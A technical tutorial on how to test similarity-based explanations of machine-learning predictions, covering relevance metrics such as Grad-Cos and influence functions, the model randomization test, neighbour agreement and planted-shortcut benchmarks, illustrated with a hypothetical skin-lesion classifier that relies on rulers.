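# How to Evaluate Similarity-Based Explanations

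## What a similarity-based explanation claims

A similarity-based explanation justifies a machine-learning model's output by showing training examples that resemble the input. For example, when an image classifier labels a photograph "cat", the software displays a few cat photographs from the classifier's training data next to the label. Seldon's *Similarity*, a documentation page for the software library Alibi Explain, gives the intended reading as "This X is a Y because a similar instance X′ is a Y." Most of the difficulty in testing these explanations comes from the word "because", which can mean several things.

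The idea grew out of case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by retrieving a similar old one. For some models, the cited examples are the ones used to make the prediction. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for instance, finds the closest stored examples and takes a vote among their labels. After training, a neural network has only its parameters, the millions of numbers that training adjusted, so someone has to decide what "similar" should mean. Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, proposed using the trained network or decision tree itself to measure distance, with medicine as the main intended application. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, noted that presenting only the nearest neighbour has shortcomings, partly because the user may not see why the cited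 case is relevant.

A separate line of work began in statistics in the 1970s and 80s, when Cook and others asked how much a fitted model would change if one of its data points were removed. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied that question to deep networks. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, then compared measures from both traditions as ways of choosing which examples to show. This section starts from their definition of a similarity-based explanation.

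### The definition, and an example

Call the input whose prediction needs explaining the case. The training set $D$ consists of pairs $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$, an input and its label. The model $f$ gives the case $x$ the label $\hat y = f(x)$. A relevance metric $R$ takes the case and one training example and returns a score, and the explanation cites the example with the highest score:

$$\bar z = \arg\max_{z_i \in D} R\big((x, \hat y),\, z_i\big)$$

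The case's label is the predicted one, because the true label is unknown when the model is in use. A metric that uses labels therefore selects examples that support the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong. In practice, users see several of the top-ranked examples. Alibi Explain returns the five most similar and the five least similar.

A hypothetical classifier takes a photograph of a skin lesion and outputs "malignant" or "benign". A doctor sees each answer beside three training photographs and their labels. Some training photographs include a ruler, which the photographer laid on the skin to show the lesion's size, and rulers appear more often next to malignant lesions. A shortcut is an incidental feature that predicts the label in the training data and that the model uses, so the ruler is a shortcut if the model relies on it.

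The example is invented but plausible. *Multi-Class CNN for Classification of Multispectral and Autofluorescence Skin Lesion Clinical Images* mentions rulers among the artefacts in the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, a standard source of training data, and *DermArtifactDB* lists ruler markings as one of seven categories of artefact in public skin images. There is direct evidence of harm from a different artefact, coloured calibration patches. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) found these patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign photographs from that archive and in none of 2,506 malignant ones. The researchers trained a standard classifier on the images, then digitally removed patches from benign test photographs and pasted patches into malignant ones. They found that the classifier partly relied on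 the patches and that pasting them into malignant photographs significantly increased misdiagnoses.

### What "similar" can mean

The plainest metrics compare two lists of numbers. For an image, the list can be the raw pixels. It can also be an embedding, the vector of internal activations by which the model represents an input. A network passes its input through successive layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before into new ones, and the usual choice of embedding is the last layer before the output. Write $\phi(x)$ for whichever list one picks. Hanawa and colleagues considered the raw input, the last hidden layer, and all hidden layers strung together, each with three ways of comparing:

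- distance: $R = -\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert^2$
- cosine: $R = \dfrac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(x')\rVert}$
- dot product: $R = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$

The cosine depends only on the directions of the two vectors. The dot product also depends on their lengths, so a training example with very large activations can outrank one that points in exactly the same direction as the test example. When computed on raw pixels, none of the three measures uses the model, so the training examples cited would be the same for any classifier and any prediction.

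The other metrics work with gradients. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss $\ell$, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The loss gradient of an example, $g(z) = \nabla_\theta\,\ell(z;\theta)$, has one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss on that example changes as that parameter moves. Two examples whose gradients point the same way would pull the model in the same direction if it trained on them. That gives the gradient dot product and the gradient cosine, or Grad-Cos:

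$$R_{\text{GD}} = g(z)\cdot g(z') \qquad\qquad R_{\text{GC}} = \frac{g(z)\cdot g(z')}{\lVert g(z)\rVert\,\lVert g(z')\rVert}$$

Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, supplied the reasoning behind these formulas. Suppose one wants to raise the model's output on $x$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The parameter change $\delta\theta = \varepsilon\,\nabla f(x) / \lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2$ does it, to a first approximation. The same change moves the output on another input $x'$ by

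$$\varepsilon\;\frac{\nabla f(x')\cdot\nabla f(x)}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}$$

If the fraction is close to 1, an update aimed at one output moves the other almost as far, and in that sense the network hardly distinguishes the two inputs. Dropping the denominator leaves the dot product of the two gradients, and dividing that by both their lengths gives the cosine. In a simple network without shared weights, the gradient dot product is a sum over products of activations, much like an embedding comparison, but with each product weighted by how strongly the neurons those activations feed affect the output. Activations that feed only neurons with no effect on the output therefore drop out of the sum.

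The derivation uses gradients of the model's output, and Charpiat and colleagues kept the loss out of it on purpose. A loss-based measure depends on the training criterion as well as on the network, and once training has converged on data with noisy labels, they argued, the leftover loss gradients point in random directions. Hanawa and colleagues use the loss gradient anyway, as does Alibi Explain. The choice has consequences, because the loss gradient depends on the training example's label and the output gradient does not. For logistic regression, a model with a single layer of weights, Hanawa and colleagues showed that Grad-Cos factors neatly:

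$$R_{\text{GC}} = \cos(r, r')\,\cos(x, x')$$

Here $r$ is the residual, the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer (a vector with 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere). The first factor can be negative only when the two examples have different labels. So a high Grad-Cos score requires both similar inputs and similar errors.

Influence functions start from a different question: what would the loss on the case be if the model had trained without example $z$? Retraining once for every training example would answer it, at a prohibitive cost. Koh and Liang instead give $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training objective and work out how the best-fitting parameters $\hat\theta$ shift:

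$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} g(z), \qquad H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla^2_\theta\,\ell(z_i;\hat\theta)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Where it curves steeply, the rest of the training data hold the parameters in place and a single example can barely move them. Where it is nearly flat, one example can move them a long way. Removing $z$ amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/N$, so the estimated change in the loss on the case is

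$$\frac{1}{N}\; g(\text{case})^{\top} H^{-1} g(z)$$

A positive value means that the example helped. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) describes this in terms of the model's confidence in its prediction, which should fall if a training example with a positive score is removed and rise if one with a negative score is removed.

If the Hessian $H$ is replaced with the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the gradient dot product, up to the constant. Two related measures in Hanawa and colleagues' comparison fall between these two. Relative influence takes the cosine of the vectors $H^{-1/2}g$, and the Fisher kernel replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to the parameters. A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so software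 approximates the product $H^{-1}g$ without building the matrix. The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, which is not the case for a deep network.

### One picture, three claims

A doctor who sees a cited photograph beside the answer "malignant" can take it to mean any of the following.

1. The representation claim: the model represents this photograph and the case alike.
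2. The causal claim: this photograph, through training, helped to produce the answer.
3. The evidence claim: this photograph is a good reason for a person to believe something about the case.

A version of the skin classifier small enough to work by hand shows the difference between them. Suppose there are twenty training photographs. Ten contain a ruler, and nine of those are labeled malignant. Of the ten without a ruler, two are labeled malignant. Suppose also that the network's embedding records only whether a ruler is present, as (1, 0) if it is and (0, 1) if it is not, and that the last layer is a logistic regression with one weight for each entry. The best fit reproduces the share of malignant labels in each group, 0.9 with a ruler and 0.2 without. A patient then comes in with a harmless mole, and the photographer lays a ruler next to it. The model outputs "malignant" with probability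 0.9.

| Training photograph | Embedding cosine with the case | Grad-Cos | Estimated change in the case's loss if removed | Probability of "malignant" after retraining without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, ruler (nine of these) | 1 | 1 | +0.011 | 0.889 |
| Benign, ruler (one) | 1 | −1 | −0.100 | 1.000 |
| No ruler, either label (ten) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 |

The case is given its predicted label, so its residual is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. Each malignant ruler photograph has the same residual, and the benign one has a residual of +0.9. The ten ruler photographs contribute a curvature of 10 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.9. The estimates in the fourth column are therefore (−0.1)(−0.1)/0.9 = 0.011 for a malignant photograph and (−0.1)(0.9)/0.9 = −0.1 for the benign one. Actual retraining changes the loss by +0.012 and −0.105, so the approximation does well here, as it should on such an easy problem.

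The benign ruler photograph ties for first place in embedding similarity, so the representation claim is true of it. But including it in the training set made the model less certain that the harmless mole was cancer. Removing it shifts the probability about nine times as far as removing any one of the nine malignant ruler photographs. Together, those nine are the entire reason for the answer, but each is nearly redundant given the other eight, so a method that removes one example at a time assigns each very little influence.

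The evidence claim fails for all ten ruler photographs, because the feature they share with the case is a ruler. One of the benign photographs without a ruler might show a mole almost identical to the patient's, and a dermatologist would want to see that photograph first. It scores zero on every metric in the table, which is correct given what this model computes.

The toy model cannot produce a training example that helps with a case the network represents differently, but Koh and Liang found some in a real network. They used 900 training images of dogs and 900 of fish to compare an Inception network, with all but its top layer frozen, and a support vector machine that compares images by pixel distance. For a test image of a fish that both classified correctly, the support vector machine behaved like a soft version of nearest neighbours, with nearby fish mostly helping and dogs mostly hurting.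 In the Inception network, some of the most helpful training images were dogs that the network represented very differently from the fish. Dogs can help because learning to recognise fish includes learning what is not a fish. Conversely, in a model that Koh and Liang trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, some training images of a 7 made the model less likely to recognise another 7.

They traced part of the gap to a term in the formula for logistic regression that scales each example's influence by how badly the model fits it. An example that the model already classifies with near certainty has a tiny loss gradient and so has almost no influence, however closely it resembles the case being explained. Outliers and mislabelled examples have a lot of influence. A list of influential examples can therefore differ sharply from a list of similar ones, even when both are correct and come from the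 same model.

The causal claim can also fail because of which examples the software ranks. Alibi Explain ranks whatever examples the user supplies, whether or not the model trained on them, so a photograph that the model has never processed can come out on top. That photograph may illustrate the representation claim well, but it cannot have caused the model's output. The distinction matters because the literature often classes similarity methods as training data attribution, the family of methods that score training examples by their contribution to a model's output. quanda's *What is Training Data Attribution?*, for example, lists them alongside methods that estimate the effect of retraining and methods that track how each example reduced the loss during training. A similarity score might predict contribution, but experiments would have to establish that.

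Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction between cause and evidence for language models in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. They call a source contributive if it influenced the output through training and corroborative if it supports what the output states. They point out that attribution methods can flag training texts whose content is unrelated to the question, and that a corroborating source need not be in the training data.

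### Faithful, plausible, useful

The vocabulary for judging explanations has settled around the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) did much to sharpen. Faithfulness, which some papers call "fidelity", is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes or learned from. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg separate both from usefulness, which is how much the explanation improves a person's performance on a stated task.

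For cited examples, faithfulness covers both the representation claim and the causal claim. One can be true when the other is false, so a report that a metric is "faithful" is incomplete unless it specifies which claim was tested. The evidence claim belongs with usefulness. Plausibility describes the reader's reaction and corresponds to none of the three claims. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as persuasiveness, regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation faithful. Three malignant lesions of about the same colour as the patient's mole would persuade many doctors, even if the model had responded only to the ruler in each picture. Jacovi and Goldberg have the same worry about a judge who mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for a model's actual reasoning in predicting that a defendant will reoffend. They suggest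 that plausibility without faithfulness may be the worst case.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a text classifier by highlighting random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users quickly learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted commas, and they make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show how the classifier reached any answer. With the skin classifier, by contrast, a faithful explanation may be useful because it is implausible. A doctor who notices a ruler in all three cited photographs has good reason to ignore the model.

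Each claim therefore needs its own kind of test. To test the representation claim, an evaluator changes the model or the input but not the training data, for instance by replacing the learned parameters with random ones and checking whether the cited examples change. To test the causal claim, the evaluator has to change the training data, either by planting a known cause in it or by retraining without the cited examples. Neither test should rely on human judgment. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. They also rule out human-provided correct answers, because these bring in assumptions about what the model ought to do, while the explanation has to cover the model's mistakes too.

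Even the right kind of test only partly measures faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results from one task or model to the next. It calls validating faithfulness an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this difficulty because any explanation simplifies the model and so will be wrong somewhere. They therefore asked for degrees of faithfulness, on particular models and kinds of input, instead of a verdict of faithful or not.

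Plausibility is easier to check than the evidence claim. Researchers can ask people for ratings, or they can screen automatically for citations anyone would find absurd, such as a dog offered as the reason for "cat". Hanawa and colleagues used automatic screening. Testing the evidence claim requires people to perform a task. Doctors would have to diagnose patients whose true condition the experimenter knows, some with the three cited photographs and some without. The experimenter would then measure how often the doctors are right, including on the harmless mole with a ruler beside it.

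## Does the explanation follow the trained model?

If a cited example reflects what a model has learned, changing the model should often change which examples are cited. The quickest way to check this is the model randomization test, which replaces the trained network with an untrained one and checks whether the ranking of the training set changes. Another quick check, neighbour agreement, compares the labels of the cited examples with the model's answer. Both tests provide evidence about the representation claim, but not about the causal claim.

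### The model randomization test

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the test for a different kind of explanation, the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's output. Some popular maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses neither a model nor training data. When the researchers replaced a network's weights with random numbers, the maps from one such method, Guided Backpropagation, hardly changed.

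Hanawa and colleagues adapted the test to cited examples. The procedure is short:

1. Build a second network with the same architecture as the trained model and random parameters.
2. For one case, score every training example with the relevance metric, once using the trained model and once using the random one.
3. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the two lists of scores.
4. Average over many cases, then repeat with freshly trained and freshly randomized models.

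The Spearman correlation uses only the order of the scores. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of training example $i$, and no scores are tied, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means that both networks rank the training set in the same order, so training did not change the citations. Near 0, the order under one network is almost no help in predicting the order under the other.

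The experiment compared 14 metrics. Nine compare raw inputs or embeddings, and five are based on gradients, including influence functions and Grad-Cos. The experiment used six datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of objects (CIFAR10), questions (TREC), news items (AGNews) and two tables of numerical features (Vehicle and Segment). The researchers trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each dataset, plus a larger network, MobileNetV2, on CIFAR10. In each of ten repetitions, they trained on a random subset of the data, from 423 examples for Vehicle to 6,000 for AGNews, and sampled 500 test cases. They then scored every example in the subset against each test case.

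These are the mean correlations for the small neural networks, for a selection of the metrics:

| Metric | MNIST | CIFAR10 | TREC | AGNews | Vehicle | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input (all three) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Last layer, distance | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Last layer, cosine | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.07 | −0.09 | 0.60 |
| Last layer, dot product | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
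| All layers, cosine | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.77 |
| All layers, dot product | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Influence functions | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Grad-Cos | −0.07 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The raw-input metrics always score 1.00 because they never use the model. All five gradient metrics scored within 0.08 of zero on every dataset and model. The embedding metrics' scores vary a lot between datasets, so the choice of pass mark matters.

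### Where to put the pass mark

Hanawa and colleagues passed the last-layer distance and cosine, describing their correlations as low on all datasets, but 0.62 and 0.60 on Segment are hard to call low. Apart from the raw-input metrics, those they failed had correlations above 0.7 on MNIST or Vehicle, but they didn't justify using that as the cutoff. In their full results, they also highlight correlations within 0.088 of zero, the 95% interval for a true correlation of zero. By that standard, the last-layer distance and cosine each pass with only three of the seven neural networks.

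Statistical significance is a poor criterion for passing because the interval shrinks as the list grows. Its half-width is about 0.088 for 500 pairs but would be roughly 0.026 for a ranking of 5,500 training examples. A small leftover effect of the architecture could then make a reasonable metric fail.

The correlation also weights every rank equally, while users see only the top few examples. Two rankings of Segment's 924 training examples could correlate at 0.6 and share none of their top five, or correlate at 0.05 and share all five. Reporting the overlap of the top five alongside the correlation would help. Two random top-five lists would share 0.03 examples on average, so even one shared example per case would be far above chance.

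### A random ranking passes

A program that ignored the model and randomly shuffled the training set each time would get an average correlation of zero, the ideal score. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, similarly proved that saliency maps made of uncorrelated noise get nearly the best possible result on the similarity measure the test commonly uses. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of randomizing the model from noise in the explanation method. They also found that Guided Backpropagation, which does badly on the test, clearly outperformed several gradient-based methods when they blurred parts of the image and tracked the change in the prediction.

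Hanawa and colleagues concluded that nobody should use this test to rank explanation methods, and the same applies to relevance metrics. Grad-Cos, which scores 0.01 on CIFAR10, is no more faithful than last-layer cosine, which scores 0.04. Influence functions pass on every dataset, but in their experiments these functions often selected the same few training examples, which had unusually large gradients, for cases of different classes.

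A useful control is to train a second network from a different random start and compare its ranking with the first network's. If two trained networks agree no better than a trained and an untrained one, the low correlation may be mostly noise. But the two trained networks may also have learned different things, and this control alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Grad-Cos can pass the test in a less obvious way. For logistic regression, it is the cosine of the residuals times the cosine of the inputs. With two classes, all residual vectors lie on one line, so the first factor is +1 if the two labels match and −1 if they differ. The learned weights then affect the ranking only through the label that the model predicts for the case. If random weights replace them, the ranking stays the same when the predicted label does (a correlation of 1) and reverses when the label flips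 (a correlation of −1). When the random model flips half of the labels, the average correlation is zero and Grad-Cos passes, even though each ranking was either unchanged or exactly reversed.

The effect is less clean in the experiment because its datasets have at least four classes. But in the logistic regressions, the input factor is the same for trained and random weights, so the near-zero correlations came entirely from the residuals. An evaluator can guard against this by giving the case the same label in both rankings and looking at the individual correlations as well as their mean. Grad-Cos would then fail outright in two-class logistic regression.

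### An informative ranking can fail

A high correlation is ambiguous too, because a layer of random weights already tends to keep similar inputs close together and dissimilar ones apart. If the raw features separate the classes well, training may not need to rearrange the inputs much. The last-layer ranking may then describe the trained model correctly and still resemble the ranking from an untrained one. This is a plausible reason for the high values on Segment, where the small network was 98% accurate with only 19 input features.

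Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected to the original test in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* because an MNIST image contains only a digit. A correct map for the trained model highlights that digit, and a map for a random model may do the same. They built tasks in which correct maps had to look different for the two models. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell which images were incomplete. In another, they added a shape to some digits and trained one network to name the digit and a second to name the modification. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks.

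Their second design carries over well to cited examples. One could train two skin classifiers on the same photographs, one to predict malignancy and the other to predict the body part shown. A metric that cites the same photographs for both probably doesn't reflect what either network learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a related check, in which they shuffled the training labels and trained the network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. If a metric cited the same photographs for a model trained on real diagnoses and one trained on shuffled diagnoses, it could not be explaining how the model connects photographs to diagnoses. Both checks require at least one extra training run.

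The strongest evidence that untrained networks can produce useful scores comes from Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*. They computed attribution scores on a randomly initialized logistic regression and three-layer network for MNIST, and on a randomly initialized ResNet-9, a small image network, for telling cats from dogs. They tested how well the scores predicted the outputs of models retrained on subsets of the data, and how well the scores identified wrong labels after they flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 1,000 examples. TRAK, a gradient-based attribution method that combines scores from several networks, did clearly better than chance on both tests, and it improved as they added more random networks. Influence functions and TracIn, a method based on gradient dot products, also beat chance, but by less.

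In a related result with the language model GPT-2, TRAK scores from the model before fine-tuning predicted the outputs of fine-tuned models slightly better than scores from the fine-tuned model did, with rank correlations of 0.182 and 0.161. The model before fine-tuning had already learned from a large body of other text, so it was not random, but it had not trained on the examples being ranked.

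So a metric can keep some of its ranking when the weights are random and still contain information about what training does. TRAK might still pass the randomization test, because two sets of scores can each be informative without agreeing. As Zhang and colleagues point out, their retraining score applies to a type of model and a training procedure, while the randomization test concerns one trained network. A ranking from an untrained network could therefore predict how such models usually respond to the data but miss whatever is peculiar to the trained network being explained.

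A failed test is most informative when the correlation is almost exactly 1, since that suggests the metric does not use the learned parameters at all. To interpret an intermediate correlation, the evaluator needs to know how much of the ranking the architecture and raw inputs would produce without training.

Two other lessons from the saliency debate apply here. First, one should randomize the whole network, because an explanation ought to stay similar if the model does. Binder and colleagues found that after they randomized a single layer of a ResNet-34, its outputs still correlated significantly with the originals, because shortcut connections carry information around each layer. Second, keeping the signs of the scores can change the result. For one saliency method, Adebayo and colleagues got a high rank correlation with absolute values, but the correlation with signed values dropped to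 zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. Influence scores also have signs, and taking absolute values would mix helpful examples with harmful ones.

### Neighbour agreement

Embedding metrics that use the last hidden layer do not depend on the output layer. If only the output layer is randomized, the model's answers become guesses, but the training examples cited as explanations stay the same. Two photographs can also be close in the embedding even though the output layer separates them. A metric can have this flaw and still pass the full randomization test.

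Neighbour agreement checks the link to the output directly by comparing the label the model predicted for each case with the most common label among the cited examples. It is important to report the result separately for the cases the model got wrong, because on correct cases any method that finds examples of the true class will match the prediction, even if the method doesn't use the model at all.

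Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and the vote of the cited examples matches the classifier's answer in 93% of cases. The invented figures below show what that average can leave out.

| | Cases | Vote matches the model | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 900 | 890 | 98.9% |
| Model wrong | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 930 | 93% |

A method that always cited examples of the true class would score 90% overall without using the model, so 93% is only slightly better. On the model's 100 errors, that method would score 0%, while the vote matches the model's answer in 40. In the other 60, the user sees examples that support a different answer from the model's.

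If there are only two classes, the vote is correct in all 60 of those cases, so it is right 950 times out of 1,000, compared with the model's 900. The cited examples are then better at the task than the model, but they explain its mistakes poorly. They could still be useful, because the model is wrong in 60 of the 70 cases where the vote disagrees with it. A doctor who took disagreement as a warning would usually be right. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the highlighted commas shows the same split between faithfulness and usefulness.

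Agreement on the errors also needs a baseline. A blurry photograph of a cat that looks like a dog may have dogs as its nearest neighbours even in raw pixels, so some agreement comes from the image itself. Running the same vote with raw-input neighbours roughly estimates how much. If the raw-pixel vote matches the model's prediction on 35 of the 100 errors and the embedding vote matches it on 40, the embedding has added very little.

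The precision depends on the number of errors, not the number of cases. With 40 agreements out of 100 errors, the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 50%. A network with 98% accuracy, like the MNIST one above, would make only about ten errors on 500 cases, which is too few for a precise estimate.

This check also doesn't work for Grad-Cos, which uses the predicted label and so almost always cites examples of that class, even when the prediction is wrong. A simple test is to give the metric a label the model did not choose. If the cited examples switch to the new label, the agreement came from the label and is little evidence of what the model computed.

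### Making the neighbours part of the prediction

Some methods try to guarantee a link between the training examples they cite and the output. Papernot and McDaniel's deep k-nearest neighbours (2018) does this by using the labels of the cited examples to choose the output. It takes the embedding of the case at each layer of the network, finds the nearest training examples at that layer, and collects their labels. It then compares the support for each possible label with the support that labelled examples outside the training set typically get, and outputs the label with the best support. If the neighbours at different layers disagree, the method gives the answer low credibility.

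The cited neighbours now help calculate the answer, much as they do in an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier. But this is a new classifier built on the old network, and where the two disagree, the neighbours explain only the new classifier's answer. Someone who wants to explain a system already in use would have to replace it with the new classifier or measure how often the two differ, which again means measuring neighbour agreement. The number of neighbours is also a problem, because the vote uses neighbours from every layer but the user sees only a few photographs.

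Representer points, which Yeh, Kim and colleagues proposed in 2018, keep the network's output and divide it among the training examples. Let $h_i$ be the last-layer embedding of training example $i$, $h$ that of the case, and $W$ the output weights. If training minimises the average loss plus a penalty $\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$, the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero at the minimum. For the usual classification loss, this gives

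$$W = -\frac{1}{2\lambda N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, h_i^{\top} \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wh = \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\frac{r_i}{2\lambda N}\,(h_i\cdot h)$$

where $r_i$ is the residual, as before. The right-hand side is the model's vector of class scores, written as a sum with one term per training example. An example contributes a lot if its embedding points the same way as the case's and the model fits it badly.

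The representer point equation holds only at a minimum of the penalized training objective. If a network was trained another way, one first has to refit its output layer with the penalty and check that the predictions barely change. Random weights are not at such a minimum, which also explains why representer points performed close to chance on the untrained networks of Zhang and colleagues.

In the skin classifier example with twenty photographs, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$ lowers the model's probability of "malignant" for the harmless mole with a ruler from 0.9 to 0.835, a score of 1.62 in log-odds. Each of the nine malignant ruler photographs contributes 0.41 to this score, or 3.71 together. The benign ruler photograph contributes −2.09, and the ten photographs without a ruler contribute nothing. The total is exactly the model's score, but the five top-ranked photographs alone add up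 to 2.06. A doctor who saw only those five would see a stronger case for "malignant" than the model's score supports, because they don't include the benign photograph that lowers it.

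## Tests with a cause planted in the training data

Planting a cause in the training data lets the evaluator test whether cited examples helped to produce the model's answer, which neither the randomization test nor neighbour agreement shows. Usually the evaluator does not know what produced an answer, and so has nothing to compare the citations with. In these tests, the evaluator alters some training examples so that the model learns something it otherwise would not, then checks whether the metric cites those examples when the model's answer depends on what it learned from them.

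1. Alter a known subset of the training data, for instance by adding a mark to photographs of one class.
2. Train the model on the altered data.
3. Confirm on new cases that the model uses the planted feature.
4. Rank the training set for those cases and measure how high the altered examples come.

### Planting the ruler

Suppose the skin classifier has 10,000 training photographs, and the evaluator pastes a ruler into 500 of them, all labelled malignant. After training, the evaluator pastes a ruler into a new photograph of a harmless mole, and the model classifies it as malignant. The metric selects ten training photographs as the explanation, and eight of them contain a ruler, so its precision among the top ten is 80%. Selecting ten photographs at random would give a precision of 5% on average, and would include three or more with rulers only about 1% of the time.

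But the 5% base rate is too easy to beat. If 2,500 of the 10,000 photographs are labelled malignant, 20% of the photographs cited by a metric that picks malignant ones at random will contain a ruler. Grad-Cos favours examples with the predicted label, so 20% is the fairer baseline for it. Comparing raw pixels can also beat 5%, because a large ruler makes two photographs look alike regardless of the model. As a control, the evaluator can train a second model on photographs in which rulers are equally common under both labels, so that rulers don't help it predict the label. If the metric cites ruler photographs just as often for the second model, its high precision on the first is not evidence about what determines the first model's answers.

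Step 3 requires running the model on each case with and without the ruler. If the answer changes from "malignant" to "benign" when the ruler is removed, the answer depended on the ruler. If it stays "malignant", something else in the photograph was enough to produce it, and the evaluator doesn't know which citations are correct. The correct ones might be photographs of similar lesions, which the score would count as errors. The invented figures below show how much this can matter. Metric A tracks the features the model uses, and metric B matches any visible ruler.

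| Precision among the top ten | Answer changes without the ruler (80 cases) | Answer stays the same (120 cases) | All 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric A | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Metric B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Only the 80 cases in the first column are a valid test, and metric A wins on those, although it loses badly when the results are averaged over all 200. The probabilities are also worth checking. If removing the ruler lowers the probability of "malignant" from 0.99 to 0.55, the answer stays the same but did depend partly on the ruler.

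Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned the check into a score for the whole model. They take images that lack the mark and that the model does not assign to the marked class $j$, add the mark, and count how many switch:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x + \text{mark}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

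They counted a model as relying on the mark if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every mark and class.

### Shortcuts, flipped labels and mixed datasets

The ruler test is an example of the shortcut design, one of three that Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) implemented in their software library, *quanda*. In their demonstration, they added a yellow box to 20% of the pomegranate images in Tiny ImageNet, a standard set of small photographs. The library can leave out cases in which the model probably did not use the shortcut. It scores the rest by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every depth of the ranking. A random ranking scores about the base rate, which is 0.05 for the rulers. This score can differ greatly from what a user experiences. For example, a metric that put ten ruler photographs at the top and scattered the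 other 490 at random would have perfect precision among the top ten, but an area below 0.08.

The shortcut design tests the causal claim for a group of examples. Because the 500 ruler photographs are largely redundant, a metric that estimates the effect of removing one photograph at a time can correctly score each near zero. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) avoid single-example scores for a related reason. Adding up such scores ignores how examples interact and over-counts near-duplicates, so they score a whole subset by how much more uncertain the prediction would be without it. One of their tests is whether the method recovers a planted set of poisoned examples.

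In the flipped-label design, the evaluator gives some training examples the wrong label (30% of them in the quanda demonstration). The quanda library then ranks the whole training set once, usually by self-influence, which is each example's influence on its own loss. The evaluator plots the share of wrong labels found at each point down the ranking and takes the area under the curve. The ranking doesn't involve any particular test case, so the result is weak evidence of whether the metric explains individual answers. It measures how well the metric finds examples that had a large effect on their own loss, which is useful for cleaning data.

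This rewards metrics that favour unusual examples, whether or not their labels are wrong. In the earlier classifier with twenty photographs, the one benign photograph with a ruler had a residual of 0.9, against −0.1 for each malignant one. Self-influence grows with the square of the residual, so the benign photograph scores 81 times as high, although its label is correct. Grad-Cos can't rank the examples at all, because the cosine of any gradient with itself is 1 and every example gets the same score. The library can also combine scores over many test cases into one ranking, which avoids the tie.

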